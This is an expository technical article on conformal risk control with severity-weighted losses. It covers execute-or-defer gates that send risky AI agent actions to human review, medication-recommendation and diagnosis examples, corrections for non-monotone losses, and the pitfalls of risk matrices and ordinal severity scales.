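# Severity-weighted losses in conformal risk control and the limits of expected-harm bounds

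## How a calibrated threshold limits average loss

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting a threshold in an automated system so that the system's average loss stays under a limit the operator chooses. A loss is a number that records how badly a single case went. The method needs past cases with known outcomes, and it works with any underlying model, good or bad. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues derived it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2024) from conformal prediction, a technique that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed from the late 1990s to attach error rates to predictions. When the loss records the severity of each error, the limit applies to expected harm instead of the number of errors.

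### Executing or deferring

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a language model, that takes actions such as tapping buttons, sending messages and changing files, as well as producing text. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when language models hand work back to people, treats every tool call or committed change as a decision to go ahead instead of asking for guidance.

A scoring model gives each proposed action a danger score s, and a gate compares s with a threshold τ. The system executes the action if s ≤ τ and otherwise defers, which means it hands the action to a person. A higher τ is therefore more permissive.

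*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate of this kind for an agent that operates a mobile phone. When the agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing, a model trained for the purpose scores the action between 0 and 1, using the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. Actions that score above the threshold go to a second model, which recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider. *CRC-Router* (2026) uses the same calibration method in medical software to choose between accepting a finding and escalating it.

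One way to set τ is to weigh the loss from a mistake against the loss from a human check. If a check has a loss of 1 and a mistake has a loss of 50, then by the formula in *Act or Escalate?* the agent should act only when its confidence is at least 1 − 1/50, or 98%. This cutoff is optimal if the agent's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so that it is right in 98% of the cases to which it assigns 98%. Any systematic bias in the probabilities raises the expected loss. Conformal risk control uses the danger score only to order actions from safer to riskier, so the score need not be a probability. It takes the error rates from a calibration set of n past cases, each with its score and a label for the harm that execution causes.

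### The rule and its conditions

Write Lᵢ(τ) for the loss on calibration case i when the threshold is τ. In the simplest version the loss is 1 if the action is harmful and sᵢ ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise, so a deferred action costs nothing. Let B be the largest loss that a single case can have, and let α, a number smaller than B, be the limit on expected loss. The rule is to take the largest τ for which

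(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no τ passes, the system defers everything. Angelopoulos and colleagues write the same rule with a parameter that, unlike τ, makes the system more cautious as it increases, so they look for the smallest value that passes.

A made-up example shows the effect of the extra B. Suppose there are nine calibration actions, three of them harmful, with danger scores of 0.31, 0.57 and 0.86. The loss is 0 or 1, so B = 1. Let α be 0.25 and the candidate thresholds be 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9.

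| Threshold τ | Harmful actions executed | Plain average (out of 9) | Average with the extra charge (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The plain average would set τ at 0.8, but the rule sets it at 0.5. With more data, the difference almost disappears. One of the tests by Feng and colleagues used n = 1,075 and α = 0.05. At those values, the rule allows 52 harmful executions in the calibration set and the plain average allows 53.

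The loss on a harmful action jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at τ = s, so on a continuous scale there may be no largest passing threshold, only a value that the passing thresholds approach. The formula in *CORA* returns that value. For example, if every action were harmful and scored exactly 0.5, every τ below 0.5 would pass and the formula would return 0.5, but a gate set at 0.5 would execute every action. Exact ties are unlikely with a finely graded score, and implementers can avoid the problem by searching a fixed, finite list of thresholds, as in the table.

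The expected loss on the next case, case n + 1, is at most α if four conditions hold. No loss may exceed B. Some setting must keep every case's loss at or below α. A gate meets this condition easily, because deferring everything brings the loss to 0. The loss must also be monotone, and the cases must be exchangeable. In practice, monotonicity and exchangeability are much harder to satisfy than the other two conditions.

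A monotone loss never rises when the system becomes more cautious. Lowering τ can only remove actions from the executed list, so each Lᵢ stays the same or falls. Monotonicity fails if caution itself causes harm, for instance when an agent waits for approval and misses the chance to stop a fraudulent payment. Without monotonicity, the guarantee can fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss for which the rule's expected loss comes as close to B as one likes, whatever α is. In their example, separate coin flips, heavily weighted towards loss, determine the losses at each of many settings. With enough settings, one will look harmless on the calibration set by luck. The rule selects it, but its expected loss on the next case is still close to B. Replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but it forces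 a lot of unnecessary caution unless the loss was nearly monotone to begin with. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces monotonicity with a stability condition. Roughly, the procedure must behave much like a reference procedure that stays within the limit when run on the full data.

Cases are exchangeable when reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable cases need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two values, each 0 or 1, that differ three times out of four. Knowing one value helps predict the other, but "0 then 1" is exactly as likely as "1 then 0".

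Agents do not fit this condition neatly, because successive steps of one task depend on each other, and apps and users change after calibration. Feng and colleagues split their data by whole task runs where they can, and they propose reweighting calibration cases by how common each app is in deployment. Angelopoulos and colleagues also bound the effect of an uncorrected mismatch. For independent cases, the limit rises from α to α plus B times the sum, over all n calibration cases, of the total variation distance between that case's distribution and the new case's. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Because the distances add up, even tiny ones can raise the limit substantially. With n = 1,000 and a distance of 0.0001 for each case, the limit rises by a tenth of B, though this is a worst case and the actual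 increase in average loss may be much smaller.

### Why the limit holds

Call the threshold that the rule picks τ̂. The proof compares it with another threshold, τ*, which nobody can compute in practice: the largest τ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, the new one included, is at most α. In symbols, τ* is the largest τ for which

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + Lₙ₊₁(τ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Lₙ₊₁ is not known in advance, but it is at most B, the value the rule uses in its place. So every threshold that passes the rule also satisfies this inequality, and τ̂ cannot be higher than τ*. If no threshold passes, the system defers everything, and τ̂ is still no higher than τ*. Because the loss never decreases as the threshold rises, the loss on the new case satisfies Lₙ₊₁(τ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(τ*).

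What remains is to limit the loss at τ*. Imagine handing someone all n + 1 cases in a shuffled pile without revealing which one is new. That person can still work out τ*, because it depends on the contents of the pile and not on the order. By exchangeability, each case in the pile has the same probability, 1/(n + 1), of being the new one. The expected loss of the new case at τ* is therefore the plain average of the n + 1 losses at τ*, and that average is at most α by the definition of τ*. The same reasoning applies to every possible pile, so it survives averaging over piles:

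E[Lₙ₊₁(τ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(τ*)] ≤ α.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the danger score, so the limit holds even when the score is useless. But with a useless score, τ̂ has to fall until few harmful actions get through, and at that threshold most harmless actions are deferred to a person too.

The expectation in the last line averages over both the new case and the calibration set that produced τ̂. The guarantee is therefore marginal, meaning that it holds on average rather than for each calibration set or case. If many operators each drew a fresh calibration set and set a threshold from it, their expected loss would average at most α. But an operator who happened to draw a calibration set of unusually mild cases will have too high a threshold, and may have an expected loss above α for as long as the system is in use.

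### How much of the budget the rule uses

Deferring everything also keeps the expected loss within the limit, so it matters how close to α the rule gets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) under the extra conditions that cases are independent draws from the same distribution, losses are never negative, and any threshold fixed in advance has zero probability of being the exact point where a case's loss jumps. For a gate, the condition on jumps means that danger scores vary continuously and τ can take any value; a coarse list of candidate thresholds leaves a somewhat larger gap below α. The proof also requires the loss at the most permissive setting to exceed the limit, a condition that their theorem omits. If an agent never did any harm, the rule would execute everything, the expected loss would be 0, and no lower bound near α could be true.

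The shortfall of 2B/(n + 1) has two sources of equal size. First, the rule counts the unseen case as a loss of B, although its real loss is often 0. Second, the running total of losses rises in steps of up to B, so the total at the last threshold that passes can be almost a full step below the budget. The same paper constructs losses for which the shortfall comes arbitrarily close to 2B/(n + 1), so neither source is an artefact of the proof.

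In practice, the average loss can be very close to the limit α. One experiment in "Conformal Risk Control" used images of the gut, in which a neural network gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp. The system marks the pixels above a cutoff, and the loss is the fraction of true polyp pixels that it misses. A lower cutoff is more cautious because it marks more pixels. The experiment pooled five public datasets, calibrated on 1,000 images with α = 0.1, measured the loss on the remaining 781, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The mean loss was 0.0987, against a theoretical range of 0.0980 to 0.1000, and the standard deviation across splits was 0.0114. If the results followed a bell curve, the loss exceeded 0.1 in a little over four splits in ten, though part of that spread is noise from measuring on only 781 images. Random splits of a single pool also make the calibration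 and test images exchangeable by construction, which is not assured when a system is calibrated in spring and deployed in autumn.

Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, improve on the original rule, which assigns the unseen case the same loss B at every setting. For each value the unseen case could take, they compute how much of the total allowed loss, (n + 1)α, the rule would leave unused and divide that remainder among the n + 1 cases. The resulting setting is never more cautious than the original and keeps the guarantee. In an image-classification test with 50 calibration cases and a 15% target, repeating this step raised the mean loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and reduced the average number of labels per answer from 10.77 to 8.92.

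The refinement helps an execute-or-defer gate less. Equal sharing gives each case at most α of extra slack, but a worst-case action newly allowed by a higher τ adds the full B, so this version of the refinement leaves the threshold unchanged. Bai and Ramdas describe a separate procedure for losses that change in steps.

### Yes/no losses

With a loss of 0 or 1, the rule turns into ordinary conformal prediction. That technique returns a set of possible answers in place of a single answer, and aims for the set to contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α. Every possible answer gets a score for how badly it fits, and the set includes all answers with scores up to some cutoff q. The loss is 1 when the true answer's score lies above q, so B = 1 and the rule requires

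(number of calibration scores above q + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Rearranged, the condition requires at least (n + 1)(1 − α) of the n calibration scores to lie at or below q. With 999 cases and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest score, which matches the standard recipe. The lower bound also tightens slightly, to α − 1/(n + 1). The same counting, applied to harmful actions, sets the threshold τ for an agent's gate. If k is (n + 1)α rounded down, τ must be below the k-th lowest danger score among the harmful calibration actions. In the made-up example, k is 2 and the second-lowest harmful score is 0.57, so the highest candidate allowed for τ is 0.5.

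A gate with a yes/no loss limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. Feng and colleagues use a yes/no harm label that covers silently altered settings, messages to the wrong recipient and unintended payments alike. *CRC-Router* likewise counts findings that the system accepted and got wrong. Such a loss treats a mistyped message and an emptied bank account as equal errors. Suppose that 5% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, and that one in a hundred of those empties an account while the rest are typing mistakes. A gate that stops every typing mistake but lets every emptied account through has an error rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of a 1% limit. A gate that stops every emptied account but lets a fifth of the typing mistakes through has an error rate of 0.99%, so it scores about twenty times worse.

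## Putting severity into the loss

To separate an emptied bank account from a mistyped message, the loss needs a number for how bad each error is. That number is the severity, W: how bad the harm is if the gate executes the action, and zero if the action is harmless. The severity-weighted loss on a case is W if the gate executes the action and 0 if it defers. In the notation of the calibration rule,

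Lᵢ(τ) = Wᵢ if sᵢ ≤ τ, and 0 if sᵢ > τ.

The rest of the rule stays as it was. The gate takes the largest τ for which

(total severity of the calibration actions with sᵢ ≤ τ, plus B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

B is now the severity cap, the largest severity a single case can have, and α is the harm budget, the chosen upper limit on expected harm per case. Both are in the same units as severity.

### From error rate to expected harm

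The weighted loss is still monotone, because lowering τ only removes actions from the executed list, and each removed action has a severity of zero or more. This requires each action's severity to be the same at every threshold. If the other conditions also hold as before, the guarantee carries over, and expected harm is at most α. Expected harm is the average severity over all cases, counting deferred and harmless ones as zero. For example, if an agent's gate lets through one harmful action of severity 50 in every 500 proposed actions, its expected harm is 0.1.

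The rule compares all thresholds, so it needs a severity for every harmful calibration action, including those the chosen threshold will defer. Someone has to judge how much damage a deferred action would have done, and the next section describes how.

A limit on the error rate limits harm only if the worst error is mild. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, give a formula for an action's worst possible expected loss when all that is known is that the true outcome lies in some set with probability at least 1 − α. If the action's worst loss is ℓ_in for outcomes inside the set and a larger ℓ_out for outcomes outside it, the expected loss can be as high as ℓ_in + α × (ℓ_out − ℓ_in). With a 95% guarantee (α = 0.05) and ℓ_in = 1, the expected loss can reach 1.45 if ℓ_out is 10, and about 501 if ℓ_out is 10,000.

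Many papers state conformal risk control for losses between 0 and 1, so severities are often divided by the cap B, which changes only the units. With severities W/B and a limit of α/B, a threshold passes if the scaled total plus 1, divided by n + 1, is at most α/B. Multiplying both sides by B gives back the original inequality, so the same thresholds pass. The scaled limit is easy to misread as an error rate. A harm budget of 0.11 with a cap of 100 becomes 0.0011, which looks like about one error in a thousand cases, but the budget would allow severity-1 harms in 11% of cases or severity-100 harms in 0.11% of them.

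### An example with three thresholds

Suppose an operator has n = 999 calibration cases and three candidate thresholds, and assigns a severity of 1 to minor harms and 100 to severe ones. The yes/no column below uses B = 1 and the severity column uses B = 100.

| Threshold | Harmful actions executed | Yes/no loss with extra charge | Severity-weighted loss with extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 2 minor | 3/1,000 = 0.003 | 102/1,000 = 0.102 |
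| Middle | 8 minor | 9/1,000 = 0.009 | 108/1,000 = 0.108 |
| Loosest | 9 minor, 1 severe | 11/1,000 = 0.011 | 209/1,000 = 0.209 |

An error-rate limit of 0.012 selects the loosest threshold, because 0.011 is under the limit and the severe harm counts as one error among ten. A harm budget of 0.11 selects the middle threshold because of the added B term. Without that term, the loosest threshold would have passed, with an average severity of 109/999, or 0.109. A single severe harm in 999 cases is weak evidence about how often such harms occur, and the B term allows for one more.

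With a harm budget of 0.10, the system defers everything. The term for the unseen case is already 100/1,000 = 0.10, so even two minor harms exceed the budget. Most of each total in the last column comes from B. A later section on the severity cap explains why and how this affects the amount of data needed.

In this example the severe action also had one of the highest danger scores, so a stricter threshold could block it with little loss of useful work. If it had instead had the lowest score of the ten harmful actions, the counts of 2, 8 and 10 harmful executions would not change. An error-rate limit of 0.010 would still select the middle threshold, but its eight harmful executions would now include the severe one. The severity-weighted figures would be 0.201, 0.207 and 0.209, so a budget of 0.11 would rule out all three thresholds, and the gate could meet the guarantee only by blocking every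 action. Putting severity in the loss changes the threshold but not how the danger score ranks actions. To let an agent do much useful work within a harm budget, the score has to rank actions by expected severity, roughly the probability of harm times its size, rather than by probability alone.

The loss should also count only what the system executes. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) reports a study of automated triage that used conformal risk control to limit how often a security alert's true label fell outside the system's set of candidate labels. In one test with a target of 0.20, the true label fell outside the set for 22% of alerts. The system had abstained on all of these alerts, and its automated decisions contained no errors. The threshold was stricter than the operator needed because every miss counted against the target was one that could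 do no harm.

### Severity limits on drug recommendations

The fullest published test of a severity-weighted limit comes from medicine. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Conformal Severity Control to calibrate a model that lists the drugs a hospital patient is likely to need. The data cover 19,135 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. A language model with eight billion parameters takes a patient's demographics, diagnoses, procedures and earlier medications, and scores each of 300 drug classes between 0 and 1. The list contains every class that scores above a cutoff. A lower cutoff is more cautious because it makes the list longer.

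Severity measures how far the list is from what the doctor prescribed, using the World Health Organization's drug classification, which is a tree. Metformin, for example, is a biguanide, and biguanides belong to the non-insulin drugs that lower blood glucose, which belong to the diabetes drugs, which belong to the drugs for the digestive tract and metabolism. Gu and colleagues use the top four levels. For each prescribed class, they find the closest class on the list. The severity is 1 minus the share of levels the two classes have in common. An exact match has severity 0, and a match on three levels has severity 0.25. If the list contains nothing from the same top-level group, the severity is 1. The patient's loss is the average severity over all the prescribed classes.

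This severity changes with the threshold, unlike W in a gate. Adding classes to the list can bring the closest match nearer but never push it further away, so the loss is monotone. The loss is 0 when the list contains all 300 classes, and it never exceeds 1.

Gu and colleagues trained the model on 60% of the patients, calibrated it on 3,826, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They also calibrated a tail version, in which a patient's loss is the average severity over the worst-matched quarter of that patient's drugs. This is a conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a fixed share of the worst cases, computed here within each patient's drugs.

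| Loss | Target α | Loss on test patients | Average list length | Share of prescribed classes on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all drugs | 0.125 | 0.1218 | 28.5 | 81% |
| Average over all drugs | 0.25 | 0.2439 | 16.4 | 66% |
| Average over all drugs | 0.35 | 0.3465 | 11.7 | 55% |
| Worst quarter of each patient's drugs | 0.125 | 0.1105 | 62.9 | 95% |
| Worst quarter of each patient's drugs | 0.25 | 0.2341 | 40.8 | 89% |
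| Worst quarter of each patient's drugs | 0.35 | 0.3449 | 30.9 | 83% |

All six losses were below their targets, most of them narrowly. Each was measured once, on one split of the data, so the table shows that the method tracks its target but not how much the result varies.

The tail version needs longer lists because a plain average can hide a bad miss. If a patient takes 40 drugs and the list has nothing close to one of them, that patient's average loss rises by only 0.025. But Gu and colleagues warn that the tail is taken within each patient. The guarantee still averages over patients, so it does not cover the worst-served ones. If 99 patients each had a tail loss of 0.20 and one had the maximum of 1, the average would be 0.208, which is within a target of 0.25.

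They also tested the extra allowance for the unseen case by drawing 100 small calibration sets at each of several sizes, with a target loss of 0.25. With 25 patients, the test loss exceeded the target in 40% of draws without the allowance and 13% with it, and the allowance added about two drug classes to each list. With all 3,826 patients, the losses were almost identical, at 0.246 without the allowance and 0.244 with it. Even without the allowance, the average loss at 25 patients was 0.245, so on this test set the allowance made overshoots less frequent but was not needed to keep the average below the target.

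The severity loss did not produce better lists of a given length. Gu and colleagues also calibrated the ordinary yes/no loss, which is the share of prescribed classes missing from the list. When they matched the average length, they got the same cutoff and identical lists, because both losses move one cutoff along the same ranking. Listing every patient's 16 top-scoring classes gave a lower average severity than their method (0.221 against 0.244) at almost the same length, though with lower precision. The severity loss does let users set the target in severity units. At the same α, it also allows shorter lists than the yes/no loss, because a near miss counts less than a full one.

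One comparison in the paper shows a larger change. Among drugs for four groups of diseases, the share with no close relative on the list fell from 34.9% to 0.8% when the calibrated method replaced a fixed cutoff of 0.25 with one of about 0.07. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer lists that the lower cutoff produces.

The loss does not penalize unnecessary drugs. A list of all 300 classes has severity 0, although no doctor could use it and some of the drugs on it could hurt the patient. Gu and colleagues add that distance in a classification tree may not match clinical harm, and that a random split of one hospital's patients does not test the method on later years or other hospitals.

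### Other ways to weight errors

Some classes have a natural order of severity, such as the stages of a disease. For these, Xu, Guo and Wei (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Ordinal Classification*, predict a range of neighbouring classes and set the loss to a weight h(y) if the true class y lies outside it. One of their examples is h(y) = y, scaled so that the largest weight is 1. On a scale from 0 (healthy) to 4, missing a true 4 then gives a loss of 1, missing a true 1 gives 0.25, and missing a true 0 gives 0. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how often healthy people get a range that excludes 0.

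The weights also shape the range, which starts at the class with the highest product of weight and estimated probability and grows from there, so severe classes enter earlier. This is the ranking by expected severity that a gate needs. A variant of the loss uses the distance between the true class and the nearest end of the range, which suits problems where the size of an error matters more than which class is missed.

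Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, put severity weights into a system that questions a patient and then gives a leading diagnosis with a list of alternatives. Half of the loss penalizes a wrong leading diagnosis, and the other half penalizes the share of the reference diagnoses that the list leaves out, with severe diseases counting double. Compared with equal weights on 490 test cases from the DDXPlus collection of patient records, the double weight reduced the part of the omission loss that came from severe diseases by 8.5%. Both versions got the leading diagnosis right in 96.4% of cases after about 3.6 questions.

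The system also had a far lower total loss, about 0.06 against 0.40 for the next best system. Much of that gap came from its longer lists, which averaged 15.2 diagnoses against the other system's 3.8. When every list had three diagnoses, the advantage shrank to about 13%.

The method of Zhou and colleagues differs from a limit on expected harm in two ways. First, it divides the severity of the omitted diagnoses by the total severity for the same patient. If all of a patient's possible diseases are severe, the double weight cancels out, and missing them adds no more loss than missing a set of mild ones. Dividing every case by the same B would preserve the weight. Second, the method guarantees that, at a given turn of the conversation, the true loss stays below the system's estimate with probability at least 1 − α. This does not limit the average loss, and the guarantee may fail once the system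 chooses its own questions and when to stop. In their tests, the loss exceeded the estimate at the moment of diagnosis in 6.9% of cases, compared with 37.4% without calibration.

*Conformal Non-Coverage Risk Control (CNCRC)* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) builds the weights into the scores that decide which answers enter the set. The method is meant to limit the risk from catastrophic omissions while keeping the sets small enough to use, and the paper reports that it met strict limits in adversarial tests.

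### When caution does harm

A gate that treats every deferral as harmless will sometimes misstate the harm. Let H be the harm caused by a person's delay or error when the gate defers an action to them. The total loss is then W if the gate executes the action and H if it defers. For a single case, this loss is monotone only if W is at least H. For example, suppose the action is to stop a fraudulent payment, so W = 0, and the delay from deferring causes a harm of 5. Moving the threshold so that the gate defers this action raises the loss from 0 to 5.

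Reducing the loss for repairs causes the same trouble. Suppose an agent deletes a file, which has severity 10 and a danger score of 0.3, and then restores it, which subtracts 10 from the loss and has a danger score of 0.6. Count the two steps as one case. At a threshold of 0.2, the gate blocks both steps and the loss is 0. At 0.7, it allows both, and the loss is 0 because the agent repairs the damage. At 0.4, it allows the deletion but blocks the repair, so the loss is 10.

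The version of the conditions in *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) allows negative losses, since it caps the loss at B and sets no lower limit. The loss could include a credit for each harmful action the gate defers, because it would still fall as the gate became more cautious. A credit for executing a useful action breaks the guarantee, because deferring that action would raise the loss.

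Two papers from 2026 give guarantees for non-monotone losses at the price of a correction to α. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, consider a fixed list of m candidate settings. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, losses lie between 0 and B, and the most cautious setting has an expected loss of at most α, then the ordinary rule keeps the expected loss below α + D, where

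D = B√(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

The correction grows slowly with the number of settings. An operator who wants the original limit can run the rule at α − D, if the most cautious setting also meets this lower limit. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the excess for this rule can be of order √(ln m / n), so a sharper proof will not remove it without further assumptions about the loss.

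For a loss with B = 1 and 100 settings, D is 0.056 with 1,000 cases and 0.018 with 10,000. Severity weights raise B, and D grows in proportion. In the example with three thresholds, adding "defer everything" gives m = 4, and with n = 999 and B = 100, D is about 4.0, or about 36 times the harm budget of 0.11. Bringing D below 0.11 would take about 1.3 million cases. Aldirawi and colleagues also give a version that uses the variance of the losses, which should help when nearly all losses are 0, as in a gate that rarely lets harm through.

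They tested the method on object detection in photographs, with a loss that combined missed objects and a penalty for too many detections. The target was 0.33, and each of 3,000 random splits used 2,500 images for calibration. The ordinary rule had an average loss close to the target and exceeded it in about 48% of splits, which is unsurprising for a rule that limits only the average. The corrected rule exceeded it in about 1% of splits and returned 8.7 detections per image, compared with 5.1 for the ordinary rule. Replacing each loss with the worst loss at any more cautious setting gave 12.6 detections per image and exceeded the target in 2% of splits. The guarantee does not explain the corrected rule's success here, because D is about 0.04, so the most cautious setting would need an expected loss of at most 0.29, and its measured loss was about 0.32.

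Angelopoulos instead estimates the correction from the data, using his stability condition. His procedure resamples the calibration set many times, measures how much the loss on a case changes when that case is left out of calibration, and subtracts the average change from α. In a test with 1,000 photographs, where the system could decline to answer and aimed for 90% accuracy when it did answer, the correction was 0.006. For the share of falsely marked pixels in polyp images, it was 0.00007. These corrections are far smaller than D, but he offers no proof that the resampling estimate is reliable. His losses run from 0 to 1, so on a severity scale that runs to 100, a correction of 0.006 would become 0.6, several times a budget of 0.11.

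### Harm compared with a person's own decision

Another option is to change what counts as harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that narrow down the possible answers and require a person to choose from those that remain. The system causes counterfactual harm when the person would have been right alone but is wrong when using it, so errors the person would have made anyway don't count.

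Nobody can observe the same person answering the same question both with and without help, so measuring this harm requires an assumption. Straitouri and colleagues assume that removing other answers never turns a right choice into a wrong one if the true answer remains available. Under this assumption, the system causes harm exactly when it removes the true answer to a question the person would have answered correctly alone. Records of people working without the system are enough to count these cases, and the count never rises as the system leaves more answers available. The loss is therefore monotone, so conformal risk control can limit it.

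No experiment can check this assumption, because it compares two versions of the same event, only one of which can be observed. Experiments can test a weaker assumption, that narrowing the options never lowers the average success rate on a given kind of case, but it gives only a range for the average harm. The lower end is the count just described. The upper end adds the cases where the person was wrong without the system and the true answer remained on offer, and there are more of these when the system removes fewer answers. When every answer is on offer, the system changes nothing and does no harm, but the upper end equals the person's own error rate. In the paper's tests with answers from two studies of human participants, the settings that made people most accurate on average were not the ones that did the least counterfactual harm.

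The same comparison gives a gate a monotone loss even when people make harmful decisions. Let the weight V be the amount by which W exceeds H, or 0 if H is larger. V doesn't depend on the threshold and is never negative, even when executing would do less harm than a person's decision. The loss is therefore monotone, and the rule can keep the expected value of V over executed actions at or below α. The total harm on a case is H plus, if the gate executes, the difference W − H, which is at most V. Total expected harm is therefore at most α more than it would be if people decided everything.

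To use V, an operator needs to know what people would have done with each calibration case, so people must decide those cases without the system. H must also stay the same at every threshold. If a stricter threshold sends reviewers so many actions that they start approving them without reading, H rises and the argument fails.

### Severity weights and weights for changed data

Severity weights are easy to confuse with importance weights, which correct for a difference between the calibration data and the cases the system meets in use. An importance weight is the frequency of a kind of case in use divided by its frequency in calibration. If payments make up 10% of the calibration actions and 20% of the actions in use, each payment gets a weight of 2 and every other action a weight of 8/9. Feng and colleagues propose weights of this type for apps. Importance weights average 1 over the calibration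 distribution and don't change what the limit means, whereas severity weights need not average 1 and change the limit from a number of errors to an amount of harm.

An operator may need both severity weights and importance weights. Because severe harms are rare, the operator may add extra examples of them to the calibration set. If this makes them ten times as common as they are in use, the rule overstates their contribution to expected harm by a factor of ten. An importance weight of about 0.1 on each severe case corrects this. Each case keeps its severity of 100 but contributes about 10 to the total.

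The severity and importance weights also multiply in the term added for the unseen case. In the rule that Aldirawi and colleagues give for changed data, that term is B times the largest importance weight, so with B = 100 and a largest weight of 2, it is 200 instead of 100. B also multiplies errors in the importance weights. At any fixed threshold, the estimate of expected harm can be off by as much as B times the average error in the weights, so with B = 100, an average error of 0.01 can shift it by one unit of severity, about nine times the budget of 0.11.

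## Scoring the severity of an agent's actions

So far we have assumed that somebody supplies the severity W. The calibration rule averages severity over the cases, so ten harms of severity 1 count as much as one harm of severity 10. An operator who assigns the scores 1 and 10 is therefore treating ten of the smaller harms as equally bad as one of the larger.

### Scales that support averaging

A scale of low, medium and high contains no such rate. It is ordinal, meaning that it ranks harms without fixing the distances between them. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 preserve that ranking, and so do 1, 10 and 100, but they can lead to different decisions. Suppose that in every 1,000 proposed actions, one gate lets through 12 low harms and another lets through one high harm. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the first gate has an expected harm of 0.012 per action and the second 0.003, so the second looks safer.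 With 1, 10 and 100, the second gate's expected harm rises to 0.1, about eight times the first's.

Averaging severity scores requires a scale on which zero means no harm and 20 is twice as bad as 10. Money lost and hours of work lost both qualify. Changing the unit, for example by dividing every severity by B, makes no difference. But adding a constant to every score would make harmless actions count against the budget.

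The weights in the previous section imply exchange rates of this sort. When Xu and colleagues weight each disease stage by its number, missing one stage-4 patient counts as much as missing four stage-1 patients. In the drug recommender of Gu and colleagues, missing four prescribed drugs by one level of the classification tree each counts as much as missing one drug that has no relative on the recommended list. Neither rate is based on measured harm to patients.

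Some operators will reject any finite exchange rate between harms because they believe no number of mistyped messages adds up to a death. They can set two limits by running the rule once with a yes/no loss that counts only the gravest harms and again with a severity-weighted loss for the rest, then using the lower threshold. Both guarantees still hold, because lowering a threshold never raises either loss.

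### Risk matrices and multiplied ranks

Instead of numbers, safety managers often use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity categories in which each cell has a label such as low, medium or high risk. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, quote the limitations listed in the international standard for risk-assessment techniques. One is that users cannot aggregate the results, because no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. Averaging over calibration cases requires this kind of aggregation. According to the standard, ratings also vary a good deal between raters, and levels for different kinds of consequence are hard to compare.

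The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a risk matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. In his counterexample, risk is frequency times severity, and more severe hazards are rarer, so that frequency = z − severity for some constant z. Suppose z is 0.75 and the line between low and high is 0.5 on both axes. A hazard of severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and risk 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard of severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and risk 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. Every medium hazard in this example carries less risk than every low one, so a manager who trusted the labels would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox also estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats another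 of his examples, in which a matrix from a US military safety standard puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the objection on real data, the frequencies of twelve blood-borne infections in Canada between 1987 and 1996. They scored the severity of each infection as a power of ten, from 10 for the mildest to 100,000 for HIV. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), which is the condition Cox had warned about, but the matrix put no real infections in the wrong order. To produce a reversal, they had to generate extra points from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, fell in a medium cell, while a common virus with a risk of at least 3 fell in a low one. The real data did show a loss of resolution, since risks within the low category varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. They advise using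 a matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them, whereas in conformal risk control the threshold follows mechanically from the scores.

In the same data, the ranking of risks depends on the numbers assigned to the severity labels. With powers of ten, HIV has a risk of 0.1 (100,000 times one in a million) and syphilis a risk of 0.06 (10,000 times six in a million). If the powers of ten are replaced by the ranks 1 to 5, which keep the order of severity, the risk of HIV falls to about a fifth of that of syphilis.

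In failure-mode analysis, engineers commonly rank each possible failure of a product from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ranks to decide which failure to repair first. A failure with ranks 10, 2 and 3 scores 60, and one with ranks 4, 4 and 4 scores 64, so the second is repaired first. That order is right only if a rank-10 harm is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a rank-4 harm, so it is wrong if rank 10 means a death and rank 4 an annoyance.

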